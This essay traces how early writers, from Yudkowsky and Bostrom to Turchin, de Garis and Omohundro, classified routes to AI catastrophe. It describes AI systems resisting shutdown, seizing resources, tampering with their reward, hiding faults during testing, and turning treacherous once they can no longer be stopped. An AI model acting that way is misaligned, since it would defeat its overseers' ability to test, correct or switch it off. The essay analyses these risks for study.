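|---|---|---|
| The first AI could not cause a global catastrophe alone | A majority could protect people from an unFriendly minority | Most builders |
| The first AI could not cause a global catastrophe alone | Just one, with human institutions, could hold off any number of unFriendly AIs | One group |
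| The first AI past some threshold could exterminate humanity | The first AI past that threshold could prevent this | One group, before anyone else |
| A single AI could exterminate humanity despite the Friendly ones | None could stop people from building more AIs | Everyone, every time |

In the last case, Yudkowsky thinks humanity is doomed, just as anyone who keeps dealing cards from a deck will eventually deal the ace of clubs. He expects the third case and concludes that the first AI must be Friendly. A lead of only six hours could be enough, since an AI that invented nanotechnology that far ahead of another might shut its rival down in that time.

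Yudkowsky also responded to people who, like Hibbard in 2003, wanted a public movement and regulation. He argued that legislation might be enough if one careless project could do only limited harm, since most researchers do not want to build an unFriendly AI. But the technology determines whether a single project can destroy the world, and legislation cannot change that. He also doubted that governments could control the ingredients for AI, because computers were already in watches and dishwashers, whereas nuclear weapons require rare materials and large installations. In his view, people had not built a dangerous AI mainly because they did not know how.

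Yudkowsky argues that preparing for a sudden jump should leave humanity better off even if none occurs. That is true of research into Friendly AI, but less clearly so of the belief that whoever comes first decides everything. If several groups believe it, each has a reason to hurry, keep secrets and skip precautions. His advice works best if the most careful group is also the fastest, and he gives little reason to expect that. The title of his 2025 book with Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, implies that no group would succeed.

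### How AI affects other risks

Yudkowsky calls AI a positive as well as a negative factor in the chapter's title because he thinks a Friendly superintelligence could help with almost any other danger. People who underestimate the power of intelligence may overlook their best hope of survival as well as the threat.

Like Bostrom in 2002, Yudkowsky wants Friendly AI to come before nanotechnology, but he adds a reason. Nanotechnology would produce enormously powerful computers, which would make it easier to build an AI but no easier to make it Friendly. Even a world that controlled nanotechnology perfectly might perish because someone used a nanocomputer to build an AI by brute force.

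Some people would prefer to upload a human being and gradually make that person superintelligent, because a kind person already has the values that an AI's builders would have to supply. Yudkowsky thinks AI will almost certainly come first. He argues that anyone able to scan and run a brain would have far more computing power than an AI needs, and that anyone able to improve the brain would have to understand it in great detail. He compares the plan to enlarging a living bird to the size and speed of a Boeing 747 without killing it, which would be harder than building the aircraft. If he is right, the selfish upload that Bostrom placed first among the shrieks is much less likely than the badly programmed machine that Bostrom placed second.

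Yudkowsky's point about computing power also changes the earlier calculation, which put humanity's chance of survival at 76 percent if superintelligence came first and 64 percent if nanotechnology did. If nanocomputers raise the later risk from AI from 20 to 30 percent, the chance of survival with nanotechnology first falls to 56 percent. Rushing to build superintelligence first would then be better than waiting as long as the risk from building it stayed below about 41 percent, instead of 33.

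## Turchin's Russian-language monograph of 2008 and his risk roadmaps

Yudkowsky's work reached Russian readers partly through Alexei Turchin, a transhumanist who translated it along with papers by Bostrom, Ćirković and others. Turchin also wrote a long survey, *Структура глобальной катастрофы*, whose English version is titled *Structure of the global catastrophe: Risks of human extinction in the XXI century* (Turchin, 2008). The Russian Transhumanist Movement sponsored the book, and Bostrom wrote a short foreword. The Future of Humanity Institute lists the foreword as *Parenthetical word* (Bostrom, 2008), almost certainly a mistranslation of the Russian phrase for "introductory remarks", which is also a grammatical term for a parenthetical word.

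Turchin made the English translation by machine-translating the Russian and correcting the result. In September 2008 he had reached page 27 of 390 and was looking for a native speaker to help. He later said that the translation had not worked well and that he was slowly turning the book's contents into articles.

Turchin's English posts from 2008 explain the book's purpose and reproduce its discussion of refuges, but they contain little about how it classified AI disasters or whether it gave them dates or probabilities. His later maps and articles are only indirect evidence of how the book treated these questions, since he may have changed his mind.

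### How one disaster changes the odds of another

Turchin described his aim in a post of 10 September 2008 on the blog of the Lifeboat Foundation, an organisation concerned with threats to human survival (*Archive for the ‘existential risks’ category*). He wanted to investigate how different disasters could interact over time, because all of them could happen in the twenty-first century. Such interactions are a weak point of Bostrom's method, which gives each danger a probability and adds them up.

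Some invented numbers show the difficulty. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance of an arms race in AI. The chance of an AI catastrophe is 20 percent if the race happens and 5 percent if it doesn't. The overall risk is:

0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 5% = 9.5%

Preventing the arms race would cut the risk almost in half, but a list sorted by cause would not show this. It would put 9.5 percent next to "AI" and nothing next to "arms race", because the race does not kill anyone directly.

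Interactions can also reduce a risk. Rees had pointed out that a large enough disaster in the near future would stop technology from advancing far enough to cause later ones. Estimating the danger from AI therefore requires some idea of what else will happen first.

Turchin was especially worried about arms races when he wrote the post, a few weeks after Russia's war with Georgia had revived talk of a cold war. He thought a nuclear war would leave some people alive in most realistic scenarios. He thought it would be worse if rival states hurried to build weapons more destructive than nuclear ones, and worst of all if one of them built a doomsday machine to deter attackers by threatening to destroy everyone. He expected this strategy to suit the weaker side in a conflict, and expected Russia's nuclear forces to be at their weakest around 2010.

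Turchin concluded that humanity would have a chance against global risks if it united but was "almost doomed" if it stayed divided into military rivals. Caplan's chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, published the same year, recommends nearly the opposite, a world of many competing governments. Caplan was concerned about a tyranny that no outsider could overthrow, whereas Turchin had in mind a weapon that every rival would need to have. Both dangers are real, so neither argument settles how many governments the world should have.

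### AI inside the refuge

In October 2008 Turchin posted the book's discussion of refuges and bunkers, which is mostly about practical trade-offs. A bigger bunker can preserve more skills, but it is harder to hide and a society can afford fewer of them. Turchin thought it would take about a thousand people to pass on the basic human trades, ten times as many as Hanson proposed for survivors who would live as hunter-gatherers. He doubted that a thousand gifted and healthy people would stay underground as a precaution, so he suggested paying them to take turns.

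Turchin also points out that humanity can last only so long in a limited number of bunkers, since each might become contaminated. He gives no figures, but as an illustration, if each of ten bunkers had an independent 5 percent chance of failing every year, the last would survive for about 58 years on average. With a hundred bunkers, the last would survive for about 102 years, less than twice as long. Trade between bunkers would spread contamination, but Turchin expects isolated bunkers to degrade faster.

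Turchin mentions AI in passing, listing it with terrorists and nanorobots among the problems that a bunker large enough to go on developing technology would share with the civilization it replaced. He also distinguishes refuges that keep out gas or disease from refuges that protect against an opponent with even a little intelligence. An island under strict quarantine might be enough against a disease that does not spread through the air, but not against someone who came looking for the survivors. Turchin mentions people who failed to get a place in the bunker, but a hostile superintelligence would be much better at searching. In *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the editors had a similar reason for thinking that refuges would not help against one.

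Turchin suggests that a bunker equipped with AI, nanorobots and biotechnology could become so self-sufficient that it would eventually run without the people inside and give rise to a "purely computer civilisation". This could happen without anyone giving a machine the wrong goal or any machine seizing power, because the builders would have wanted a shelter that could run itself.

The result resembles Bostrom's Mindless Outsourcers scenario, but Bostrom blames competition, and people in a sealed bunker might face none. Turchin gives the idea only one sentence and does not explain what happens to the occupants. They might die out, upload themselves or hand over more and more of the work, and each outcome would call for a different moral judgment.

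He is also doubtful about robotic bunkers that would store frozen embryos for hundreds or thousands of years and then raise the children. He writes that if such bunkers were possible, robots would probably be living on Earth when the children came out. He also wonders what a child raised by robots would think it was, since a child raised by wolves thinks it is a wolf.

### Jupiter, alien signals and the search for a complete list

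A shorter version of the book was in print by September 2008 under the title *War and 25 Other Scenarios of the End of the World*. The publisher chose that title in place of Turchin's own, *Gnoseology of Catastrophes* (gnoseology is the theory of knowledge). Turchin summed up the book's main idea by equating the end of the world with people's failure to foresee what is coming. This can't be literally true, because people have never been able to predict the future very well and they are still here. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that the more powerful a technology is, the less chance there is to recover from its unforeseen effects.

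Turchin's articles from this period cover dangers that most lists leave out. In one, he considers whether someone could set off a fusion explosion in a giant planet such as Jupiter, perhaps as an act of war in space. He called it an attempt to collect information, not a scientific article, and concluded that the possibility could not be ruled out. He also passed on a Russian researcher's warning that Callisto, one of Jupiter's moons, might explode. The researcher wanted to send a space mission there, and Turchin replied that drilling into the ice might trigger the explosion. Turchin said he could not prove such ideas but wanted people in other countries to check them.

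Bostrom's approach makes entries like these hard to exclude. A danger belongs on the list until someone refutes it, as with the fear that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere, and suggesting a danger takes much less work than refuting one.

Turchin's 2008 articles also include "Is SETI dangerous?", whose title refers to the search for signals from extraterrestrial civilizations. In 2018 he published an article on the risk of finding an alien AI during that search. The worry is that a signal might contain a program and people might be curious enough to run it. If the earlier article made the same argument, it added a route that Bostrom's 2002 paper lacks. The AI's goals would come from neither its builders nor competition on Earth, and Friendly AI research would give no protection if the people who ran the program did not understand it.

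*Futurology. XXI Century* (2013), by Turchin and Mikhail Batin, is subtitled "Immortality or Global Catastrophe" and describes a choice between two paths that humanity might face this century. Turchin and Batin hoped to persuade readers to take practical steps towards the better one. By then Turchin was working for a life-extension foundation in Moscow, according to the Arch Mission Foundation's short biography *Alexey Turchin*. Someone who hopes that technology will abolish ageing has a strong reason to look for ways to make technology safe before considering whether to give it up.

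### The typology map of 2015

Turchin became better known in English for large one-page charts, which he called maps or roadmaps. He thought they attracted more interest than plain text with mostly the same content. In *A map typology of human extinction risks* (2015), posted on the forum LessWrong, he traced his map of dangers back to the Russian book.

In 2008 Turchin gave the manuscript to a family friend, a geologist named Aranovich, for review. They discussed a hypothetical probe that would melt its way to the Earth's core. Ćirković had warned that it might leave a channel through which gases could escape from the core and kill everything on the surface. Aranovich mentioned that his institute had designed a simpler and cheaper version, powered by a nuclear reactor, that could travel 1,000 kilometres in a month. Turchin asked whether anyone had analysed its safety, and Aranovich said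 no. The institute had no money to build the probe, but Turchin was struck by how easily he had learned of a new way to destroy humanity. He reasoned that if a friend who did not study such risks knew of one, scientists in other fields must know of many more.

He therefore set out to make a complete list, which soon reached about a hundred entries. He arranged them in something like a periodic table, by the basic mechanism of each risk and the historical period in which it could happen, and graded them as main, possible or hypothetical. The table's two axes describe how and when a disaster would come, so they are more useful for preventing one than Bostrom's 2002 classes, which group dangers by what is left afterwards.

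Turchin hoped that the table would help to predict new risks. Chemists could predict undiscovered elements from gaps in the periodic table because its rows and columns follow a regularity in nature. Turchin's periods follow a forecast by Ray Kurzweil, in which technology grows exponentially and produces "super technologies" around the middle of the century. A gap in Turchin's map may therefore indicate a danger nobody has thought of, or nothing at all, but it is still a good prompt to consider whether a danger exists there.

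Such a map might also give someone ideas for causing a disaster. Turchin had offered prizes for improvements to an earlier map of ways to prevent disasters, and said they helped a great deal. He offered none for the map of dangers because he didn't want people to be too creative. He asked readers to message him privately about anything too dangerous to publish, and to keep the details to themselves if even a mention would make extinction more likely.

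Readers praised how systematic and complete the map was, but some found entries redundant or contrived. One reader complained that it mixed human extinction with the collapse of civilization, included things that merely sound bad, such as fascism, and left out voluntary extinction. Turchin replied that collapse and dangerous ideologies make extinction more likely, and promised to move them to a separate line at the bottom as "second level risks". This change sensibly separates things that kill people from conditions that make the killing more likely, such as the arms race in the example above. Turchin and Denkenberger later catalogued the risks of AI alone, sorted by how intelligent the machine is, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (2018).

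### Where the 50 percent came from

Another reader asked how Turchin had arrived at the probabilities in the map's columns for 2030 and 2050. He answered that the figures were "more or less arbitrary". He meant them to show that the risks were high and growing, and that the total was around 50 percent, in line with other authors' estimates. He cited Leslie's estimate of 30 percent in 200 years and Rees's of 50 percent in 100 years.

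Neither Leslie's figure nor Rees's supports the total. Leslie's 30 percent covered the next five centuries rather than two, which would come to about 7 percent a century if the danger stayed constant. Rees's 50 percent was mostly for setbacks that humanity would survive. The total therefore confuses collapse with extinction, as one reader complained the map did.

The map is still useful despite the mistake, because its categories do not depend on its probabilities. But the mistake shows how estimates in this field can gain authority as people repeat them. Leslie and Rees gave personal judgments, and Turchin changed what those judgments referred to, then divided the total among specific dangers. Someone reading a single cell of the map could not know this. Turchin admitted the arbitrariness as soon as someone asked, and planned another map to compare different authors' estimates and definitions.

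### AI as danger and remedy in the prevention roadmap

The other main map, which Turchin (2014) kept revising until at least 2017, covers ways to prevent a catastrophe. In it, he borrows heavily from the writers he had translated. For instance, he quotes Bostrom's definition of a singleton and describes a hypothetical "Super AI" that would prevent all risks and provide immortality and happiness.

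Turchin (2018), in *Approaches to the Prevention of Global Catastrophic Risks*, explains the principles behind the map. Plan A is to prevent a catastrophe, and Plan B is to survive one. Plan C is to leave records, perhaps on the Moon, from which a later civilization might revive humanity if nobody survives. Plan D consists of long shots such as asking aliens for help. He also lists "bad plans" that would do more harm than good, such as depopulation, Luddism, or causing a small disaster to stop progress. However, he accepts bans on particular technologies as a realistic early measure, so he would reject a general version of Joy's remedy but allow a narrow one.

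Plan A depends on keeping dangerous technologies away from dangerous people. Turchin's examples of such people include terrorists, rogue dictators and an AI programmer who "overestimates his ability to control AI". Like the builders in Yudkowsky's chapter, the programmer means no harm, but his access to the technology makes him dangerous, as it does the others. This framing makes prevention a problem of surveillance, because someone has to know what everyone with access to a dangerous technology is doing and be able to stop them.

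Turchin describes four ways to achieve such control. Governments could cooperate through something like a stronger United Nations, or citizens could watch one another. A Friendly AI could take over, or a totalitarian government could do so after a world war. He stresses that he does not recommend the last. He thinks all four would lead to nearly the same result, a global system that combines surveillance and some form of AI.

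Turchin notices that using AI to prevent disasters is circular, because AI is both the best instrument for preventing them and their main source. People would get only one attempt at building a world-governing superintelligence, since an unfriendly one would prevent anyone from building another. He thinks that an AI able to take over the world would have to be a military AI at some stage, and he considers success at the first try very unlikely. He nevertheless calls global control by a superintelligence the most stable long-term solution. Such a system could be very stable once built, but that is a poor reason to try building it if the attempt is very likely to fail. Turchin also mentions that an AI that does not improve itself and is built solely to help with other risks might avoid some of the danger.

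He advises preparing every plan at once, for example by founding a colony on Mars while working on Friendly AI on Earth. If Plan A works with probability a, and Plan B works with probability b when Plan A has failed, the chance of survival is:

a + (1 − a) × b

If the main plan has a 50 percent chance of success and the backup has a 20 percent chance of working when the main plan fails, humanity's chance of survival is 60 percent. This is a good reason to build refuges against pandemics or nuclear war. But the backup's chance of working is close to zero against a superintelligence that can search every bunker and reach Mars. Turchin's layered defence is therefore weakest against AI, which he calls the biggest existential risk.

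In 2008 Turchin complained that language and cultural isolation kept Russian and Western researchers from knowing about one another. In a September 2019 newsletter, he wrote that most work on existential risks was still happening in the West, especially in the United States, Britain and Sweden. He argued that even the best policies there might not help if a catastrophe began somewhere else, and he thought Russia was a plausible starting point because it combined advanced technology with poor management and a high tolerance for risk.

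## Which routes to AI catastrophe had been distinguished by the end of 2009

Turchin feared that military rivals would end up building doomsday weapons. In *The Artilect War*, Hugo de Garis predicted that people would go to war over AI itself before any dangerous machine existed. De Garis, who directed an artificial-brain project at Xiamen University in China, made the argument in a 2005 book and again in a short paper about three years later. He calls the machines "artilects", for artificial intellects.

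### De Garis and the war over whether to build AI

De Garis begins by comparing the raw speed of brains and computers. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with about 10⁴ connections that carry at most 10 bits a second, for a total of about 10¹⁶ bits a second. A hand-held device that stored one bit on each atom and switched it in a quadrillionth of a second would reach about 10⁴⁰ bits a second, a trillion trillion times more. He expected such storage by about 2020, which was far too early. He also concedes that speed alone does not produce intelligence, since the fastest computers of his day were close to the brain's speed but nowhere near its intelligence.

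De Garis expects the prospect of artilects to divide humanity. "Cosmists" want to build them, almost as a religion. "Terrans" want to stop this, because a vastly superior machine might come to see people as pests and wipe them out. A third camp, the "Cyborgs", hopes to become artilects by adding components to their own brains, which Terrans see as the same threat. He thinks that commerce and the rivalry between China and the United States will keep the research going, so the Terrans can't count on a ban.

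De Garis argues that the Terrans have to strike while their opponents are still human, because no human army could defeat artilects once they exist. The Terrans would rather kill a few million Cosmists than risk billions of lives. But the Cosmists can follow this reasoning and will arm themselves in advance. He concludes that the war will come late this century and kill billions.

The predicted death toll is the weakest part of de Garis's argument. He extends a trend from the Napoleonic wars (1 million dead) through the First World War (20 million) to the Second (50 to 100 million), but three of the largest wars cannot show how likely or how deadly the next one will be. He also reports that audiences at his talks usually split somewhere between 40–60 and 60–40 on whether to build artilects despite the risk, but people can disagree about that without being willing to kill one another.

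The point about timing is stronger, and it would hold even if artilects were impossible, as long as both sides believed in them. In 2002 Bostrom defended a preemptive strike, as a last resort, on a country that refused to regulate nanotechnology. Someone who feared superintelligence as much as nanotechnology could use the same argument to justify attacking an AI laboratory, though Bostrom's paper does not consider that case.

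Even billions of deaths would not be an existential disaster by Bostrom's definition if the survivors recovered. A Terran victory followed by a permanent ban on artilects could be what he called a crunch. After a Cosmist victory, the outcome would depend on how the artilects behaved.

The idea is older than the taxonomies. In *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, Finney (1997) told a mailing list about a *Wired* interview in which de Garis described the two camps. In Finney's summary, the Cosmists escape into space and leave the Earth to the Terrans, which sounds less violent than the later version. *The Artilect War* (de Garis, 2001), an early draft of the book, has a chapter on each camp and another on the war. Bostrom's long reference list of 2002 includes Warwick but not de Garis.

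### Why different goals lead to the same behaviour

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued against the idea that an AI with a harmless goal will be harmless. The paper appeared in a conference volume in February 2008. Omohundro uses "drive" to mean a tendency that will be present unless the designers explicitly counteract it, so the word doesn't imply feeling or instinct. The whole paper is about convergent subgoals, which Yudkowsky had described in 2001 as one topic among many in a long design manual.

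Omohundro gave a ten-minute version in Memphis in March 2008. The transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), describes a robot that wants only to play chess. It has a strong reason to improve its software, because an improvement would help in every later game. But a change that slightly altered its goal would spoil them all, so it first needs to understand itself and state exactly what it wants. It will resist being unplugged, because it can't play chess while it is switched off. It will also try to acquire space, time, energy and matter, which help with almost any goal, and nothing in its goal makes it care whom it hurts. Omohundro expects it to break into other machines, copy itself and behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

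Omohundro also explains why the original design hardly matters. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, and other people can take advantage of them. Markets and natural selection remove only the inconsistencies that competitors are already exploiting. A machine that can inspect and rewrite itself has a reason to remove every inconsistency it has the resources to remove. He therefore expects neural networks, theorem provers and all other designs to converge on one kind of agent, which maximises the expected value of a utility function (a numerical score for outcomes).

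The consistency argument in "The Basic AI Drives" does not fully support its conclusion, because consistency does not determine what an agent wants. A machine that prefers to play one game and then stay switched off has no circular preferences and little use for resources beyond that game. The drives are a serious danger when more time and matter would always help the machine achieve its goal. It takes a separate argument to show that builders will choose such goals.

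Omohundro's paper covers the systems that his audience was working on, but only once they had become powerful enough to model and improve themselves. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a post on the Utrecht University blog Responsible Intelligent Systems, is therefore not quite right that the paper is about AIs of the kind that already exist, for which the goal always justifies the means.

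He allows three exceptions to the rule that an AI will protect its goals. Two are obscure cases, in which a goal refers to its own stored description or the description is so bulky that deleting unused parts is worthwhile. The third, which he credits to Carl Shulman, is more troubling. An AI in a conflict might add a desire for revenge to its own goals and show its rival the change, because a threat that would leave the AI worse off if carried out deters nobody unless the AI would want to carry it out.

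### Twelve routes compared

In the table, "argued" means that a work explains how the route would lead to disaster, "mentioned" means that it refers to the route without explaining this, and "absent" means that it does not include the route among the AI dangers it describes. The first column covers only the failures and philosophical crises in the nearly 300-page design document of 2001. Rees and Posner have no column because they did not separate one AI danger from another. Turchin has none because his English posts of 2008 contain little on the subject.

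| Route | Yudkowsky 2001 | Bostrom 2002 | Bostrom 2003–04 | De Garis 2005 | Yudkowsky 2008 | Omohundro 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mis-specified goal | Argued | Argued | Argued | Absent | Argued | Argued |
| Means turned into end | Argued | Argued | Absent | Absent | Argued | Absent |
| Tampering with one's own reward | Argued | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Argued |
| Wrong moral theory | Argued | Mentioned | Argued | Absent | Argued | Absent |
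| Capture by a small group | Absent | Argued | Argued | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| A single upload's takeover | Absent | Argued | Absent | Absent | Mentioned | Absent |
| Competitive erosion of values | Absent | Argued | Argued | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| War between AIs | Absent | Absent | Mentioned | Absent | Mentioned | Mentioned |
| War among humans over AI | Absent | Absent | Absent | Argued | Absent | Absent |
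| Deliberate malice | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Mentioned |
| Deception during testing | Argued | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Suffering of digital minds | Absent | Absent | Mentioned | Absent | Absent | Absent |

De Garis has a single entry, although his Terrans also fear that artilects will exterminate humanity. That fear fits none of the rows because he does not explain what would lead artilects to decide this. He expects engineers to evolve artilects rather than design them, and infers only that their behaviour will be too complex to predict.

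Two of the five failures labelled in 2001 involved tampering with reward, but Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter does not cover it. The chapter's example of an AI that makes tiny smiling faces comes close, but that AI feeds pictures to its recogniser without altering the recogniser itself. Omohundro did address the problem. If his chess robot's goal is to maximise a register of its wins, it can do so without playing. His remedy is to state the goal in terms of what should happen in the world. This is simple enough for chess but much harder for human happiness, which Hibbard wanted his machines to serve.

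The row for deception is emptier than one would expect, since most of the argument for this risk was in print by 2008. In 2001 Yudkowsky had imagined an AI clever enough to conceal its own faults. The smiling-faces machine he described in 2008 passes its tests by being helpful, without deceiving anyone. Omohundro's robot tries to stay switched on, but it openly fights the person at the plug, when it would do better to behave well until nobody could unplug it.

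Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) drew this conclusion just after the period, in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that unsafe AIs "might actively mimic safe benevolence until they became powerful", since an AI could not work towards its goals if people destroyed it. Engineers might catch the smiling-faces machine by giving it great power in a simulation and watching what it did, but a deceptive AI that recognised the simulation would pass that test too.

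Three works mention conflict between AIs, but none argues that a war between AIs would be a catastrophe in its own right. In *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, Turchin and Denkenberger suggest this is because earlier authors typically assumed that the first superintelligence would be overwhelmingly stronger than any rival and could win with hardly a fight. They point out that the size of this advantage depends on how close the competitors are. They estimate that if a thousand teams succeeded at random moments within one year, the second AI would appear about eight hours after the first. Yudkowsky thought a lead of six hours could be enough, so by his standard even this crowded race might have a clear winner. War is more likely if the first AI needs months to disarm its rivals.

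These works hardly discuss deliberate malice, which is their strangest omission. The only mention is Omohundro's passing example of a "malicious arsonist agent" that gives a book-loving AI the goal of burning books. Bostrom ranked malicious misuse of nanotechnology as a greater risk than accidents, because responsible engineering can prevent most accidents. Nobody knew how to prevent the AI accidents that he and Yudkowsky feared, which may be why they concentrated on those. Yudkowsky also thought that few people would destroy the world on purpose.

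But a few people who want everybody dead might be enough, and their task is easier than that of a group that wants to rule. To rule through a superintelligence, the group has to make it obey. People who want everybody dead can skip that step if most carelessly chosen goals would lead a superintelligence to kill everyone anyway. Even so, Bostrom argued in two papers that capture was a danger, and nobody in the table argued the same of deliberate destruction.

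In the upload row, one route can lead to another. Yudkowsky warns in his 2008 chapter that a person with greatly enhanced intelligence would also be a global risk. The first danger he considers from an evil person of this kind is that they might be creative enough to build a self-improving AI.

The only mention of suffering in digital minds concerns Bostrom's conscious workers who never have any fun. Hanson had gone further in 1994, describing the torture of copies made from a stolen upload. De Garis called for a new branch of ethics to consider the rights of artilects but did not discuss whether they could suffer. Bostrom named a related danger "mind crime" only in 2014.

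The table omits some shorter works of the period. Turchin and Denkenberger mention a "humorous but frightening" table of ways Friendly AI could fail, which Yudkowsky drew up in 2003. Yudkowsky and colleagues cite Shulman's July 2009 conference paper when discussing an arms race that the competitor most willing to trade safety for speed might win. Such a race could end in disaster without the fighting that de Garis predicted.

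### What a longer list proves

Twelve routes sound more alarming than one. Whether they are depends on how they relate to each other. Bostrom's method of adding up the probabilities of separate disasters, which he calls the direct way, works only if no two of them can happen together. Suppose that there are five routes, each with a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster:

| How the five routes are related | Chance of at least one | Calculation |
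|---|---|---|
| They exclude each other | 25% | 5 × 5% |
| They are independent | 22.6% | 1 − 0.95⁵ |
| They always occur together | 5% | The chance of any one of them |

With five small probabilities, the combined probability is about the same whether the routes are mutually exclusive or independent, but the difference grows as routes are added. At 5 percent each, twelve routes have a combined probability of 60 percent if they are exclusive and 46 percent if they are independent. Twenty-one exclusive routes would add up to 105 percent, which is impossible.

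Adding the figures is correct if each one is the chance that a particular route causes a final disaster first, because humanity can suffer only one such disaster and the routes therefore exclude each other. In the independent case, those chances would be about 4.5 percent each instead of 5. But estimating them requires considering each danger with all the others in mind, which someone does not do by separately considering how likely a faulty goal is and then how likely a selfish upload is.

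A larger error comes from the condition that many of the routes share. A wrong goal, a wrong moral theory and a tampered reward can all cause a catastrophe only if people build a powerful AI and fail to control it. Suppose that there is a 10 percent chance of this, and that each of five routes then has an even chance of leading to disaster, independently of the others. Each has an overall probability of 5 percent, as before, but the total is:

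10% × (1 − 0.5⁵) ≈ 9.7%

Adding the five figures would still give 25 percent, although the disaster cannot be more likely than the condition it depends on, which has a probability of 10 percent. A sixth route of the same kind would raise the sum by 5 percentage points but the true probability by less than 0.2 percentage points.

Omohundro's argument is a reason to expect this kind of overlap. If an AI that plays chess, one that imposes communism and one that collects smiles would all resist shutdown and seize resources, all three would lead to much the same disaster.

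But the shared condition does not apply to every route in the table. De Garis's war could kill billions even if nobody built an artilect, so it belongs on the list as a separate danger. Capture by a small group requires an AI that its owners control. For any one machine, capture and loss of control therefore exclude each other, so adding them is correct.

Work on control can also make capture more likely. Suppose that people build a superintelligence, that it always causes a disaster if nobody can control it, and that a selfish group has a 20 percent chance of capturing it if somebody can. If the chance of control is 50 percent, the total risk is 60 percent, with 50 from lack of control and 10 from capture. Raising the chance of control to 90 percent cuts the total to 28 percent, but the part from capture rises from 10 to 18.

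### Fixing one route and missing the next

A long list of routes may be poor evidence that the total risk is high, but it is still useful as a checklist. In the example with the shared condition, making one of the five routes impossible lowers the total only from 9.7 to 9.4 percent, and closing four would still leave a risk of 5 percent. Designers who knew of only one route and closed it would think they had removed the danger when they had hardly reduced it.

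Omohundro describes a series of repairs that fail in this way. Designers who don't want an AI to modify itself might block its access to its own code, but a capable AI would treat the barrier as a problem to solve. They might instead give it a revulsion to changing its code, but it could then build another agent to do the forbidden computations, or run a new layer of software on top of the old and change only that. Omohundro thought it hopeless to block every such path, and wanted designers to work on what self-improving systems would do with their abilities. Repairing the chess robot's goal also leaves a problem. Once the goal refers to real games, the robot has no reason to inflate its register, but it will still resist anyone who tries to switch it off.

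A checklist can include only the routes that somebody has thought of, so Bostrom put an entry for "something unforeseen" in each of his four classes. He ranked it seventh of the eleven bangs, above physics disasters and asteroids. An engineer relying on the works in the table would have found no argument about a malicious builder, and would have needed the 2001 manual for one about an AI that hides its faults.

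Lowering the probability of the shared condition is less sensitive to such gaps. If better control, or a decision not to build the machine, cut that probability from 10 to 5 percent, the total in the example would fall to 4.8 percent. The reduction would also apply to any unlisted route that depended on the same condition.

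## From Bostrom's early categories to the malignant failure modes of 2014

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom replaced the bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers of his earlier classification with four new classes. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he described three ways an AI project could go irreversibly wrong, but did not sort them by those classes. Much of the book's material on AI disasters was already at least a decade old when it was published, though the endnotes do not always credit the earlier versions.

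### The four classes of 2013

In 2002 Bostrom sorted disasters by whether people became posthuman. In 2013 he asked instead whether humanity reaches technological maturity, the point at which its productivity and its control over nature are close to the highest possible. He uses "humanity" to mean all intelligent life that originated on Earth.

| 2002 class | Nearest 2013 class | Meaning in 2013 |
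|---|---|---|
| Bang | Human extinction | Humanity dies out before technological maturity |
| Crunch | Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity |
| Shriek | Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches maturity in a hopelessly flawed way |
| Whimper | Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, then loses them for good |

The rows match only roughly. A bang had to be fairly sudden, but extinction in the new scheme can take any length of time.

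The whimpers changed most. The main one in 2002 was evolutionary competition that destroys what we value. Bostrom moved it to the flawed realisation class, in a subclass for civilizations that start well but cannot last, along with Hanson's wasteful race to settle space. He put a future of rich but unconscious machines in another subclass of flawed realisation, for civilizations that never put their technology to good use. Little remained in the subsequent ruination class except the other 2002 whimper, an attack by aliens, to which he added interference by whoever might be running our world as a simulation. He thought we need not worry about this class, because all we can do about it now is reach maturity in good condition.

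How to classify a case of destructive competition therefore depends on whether decline was already unavoidable when the civilization matured. That would be hard to judge at the time, since a doomed civilization might look healthy for thousands of years.

Technological maturity is easier to recognise than posthumanity, because one can judge a civilization's abilities without deciding what kind of beings should live in it. But replacing posthumanity with technological maturity does not answer Cremer and Kemp's objection, because a billion years of sustainable, equitable life without major technological progress would still count as an existential catastrophe, now classified as permanent stagnation.

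### An AI that outlives its makers

An AI killing everyone did not clearly fit the definition of a bang, because an intelligence that people built on Earth would still be running. The 2013 scheme covers this case, provided the AI counts as intelligent life.

An AI that kills every human being could fall under any of three categories, depending on what becomes of the AI. If it spreads through the galaxy, masters every possible technology and uses it all for calculation, the outcome is a flawed realisation. If it works on its problem with the computers already on Earth and never develops further, the outcome is permanent stagnation. If it breaks down after a month and leaves nothing behind, the outcome is human extinction.

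Bostrom seems to accept this reasoning, since he puts the replacement of biological minds by unconscious machines under flawed realisation. But this only partly solves the problem, because the same killing still falls into different classes depending on what the machine does afterwards, and "human extinction" may leave out the AI disaster that most people would expect it to include. If a machine does not count as intelligent life, all three cases are human extinction, so anyone estimating the probability of extinction still has to decide first whether it counts.

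In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes an existential catastrophe as a future "mostly void of whatever we have reason to value". This description covers a galaxy full of paperclips, whether or not the machine that made them is alive. As with the shrieks, though, to apply it a reader needs some idea of what is valuable.

### What makes a failure malignant

Most AI projects that fail will do no lasting harm. They may run out of money or never reach superintelligence. Bostrom calls such failures benign. A malignant failure causes an existential catastrophe, so it can happen at most once, and nobody gets a second attempt. Only a project that has done most things right can fail this badly, because a weak machine that misbehaves does limited damage. The machine needs a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough to take over the world.

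Tests might not reveal the problem in time, because an AI with bad goals could behave well until people could no longer stop it, as Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues had pointed out in 2010. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn. He imagines decades in which smarter cars crash less and smarter military robots kill fewer civilians. Engineers conclude that smarter machines are safer, which is true until the machines become smart enough to plan around their makers. He adds that an AI might even let itself be switched off if its malfunction would teach the engineers a false lesson and lead them to trust a successor with similar goals.

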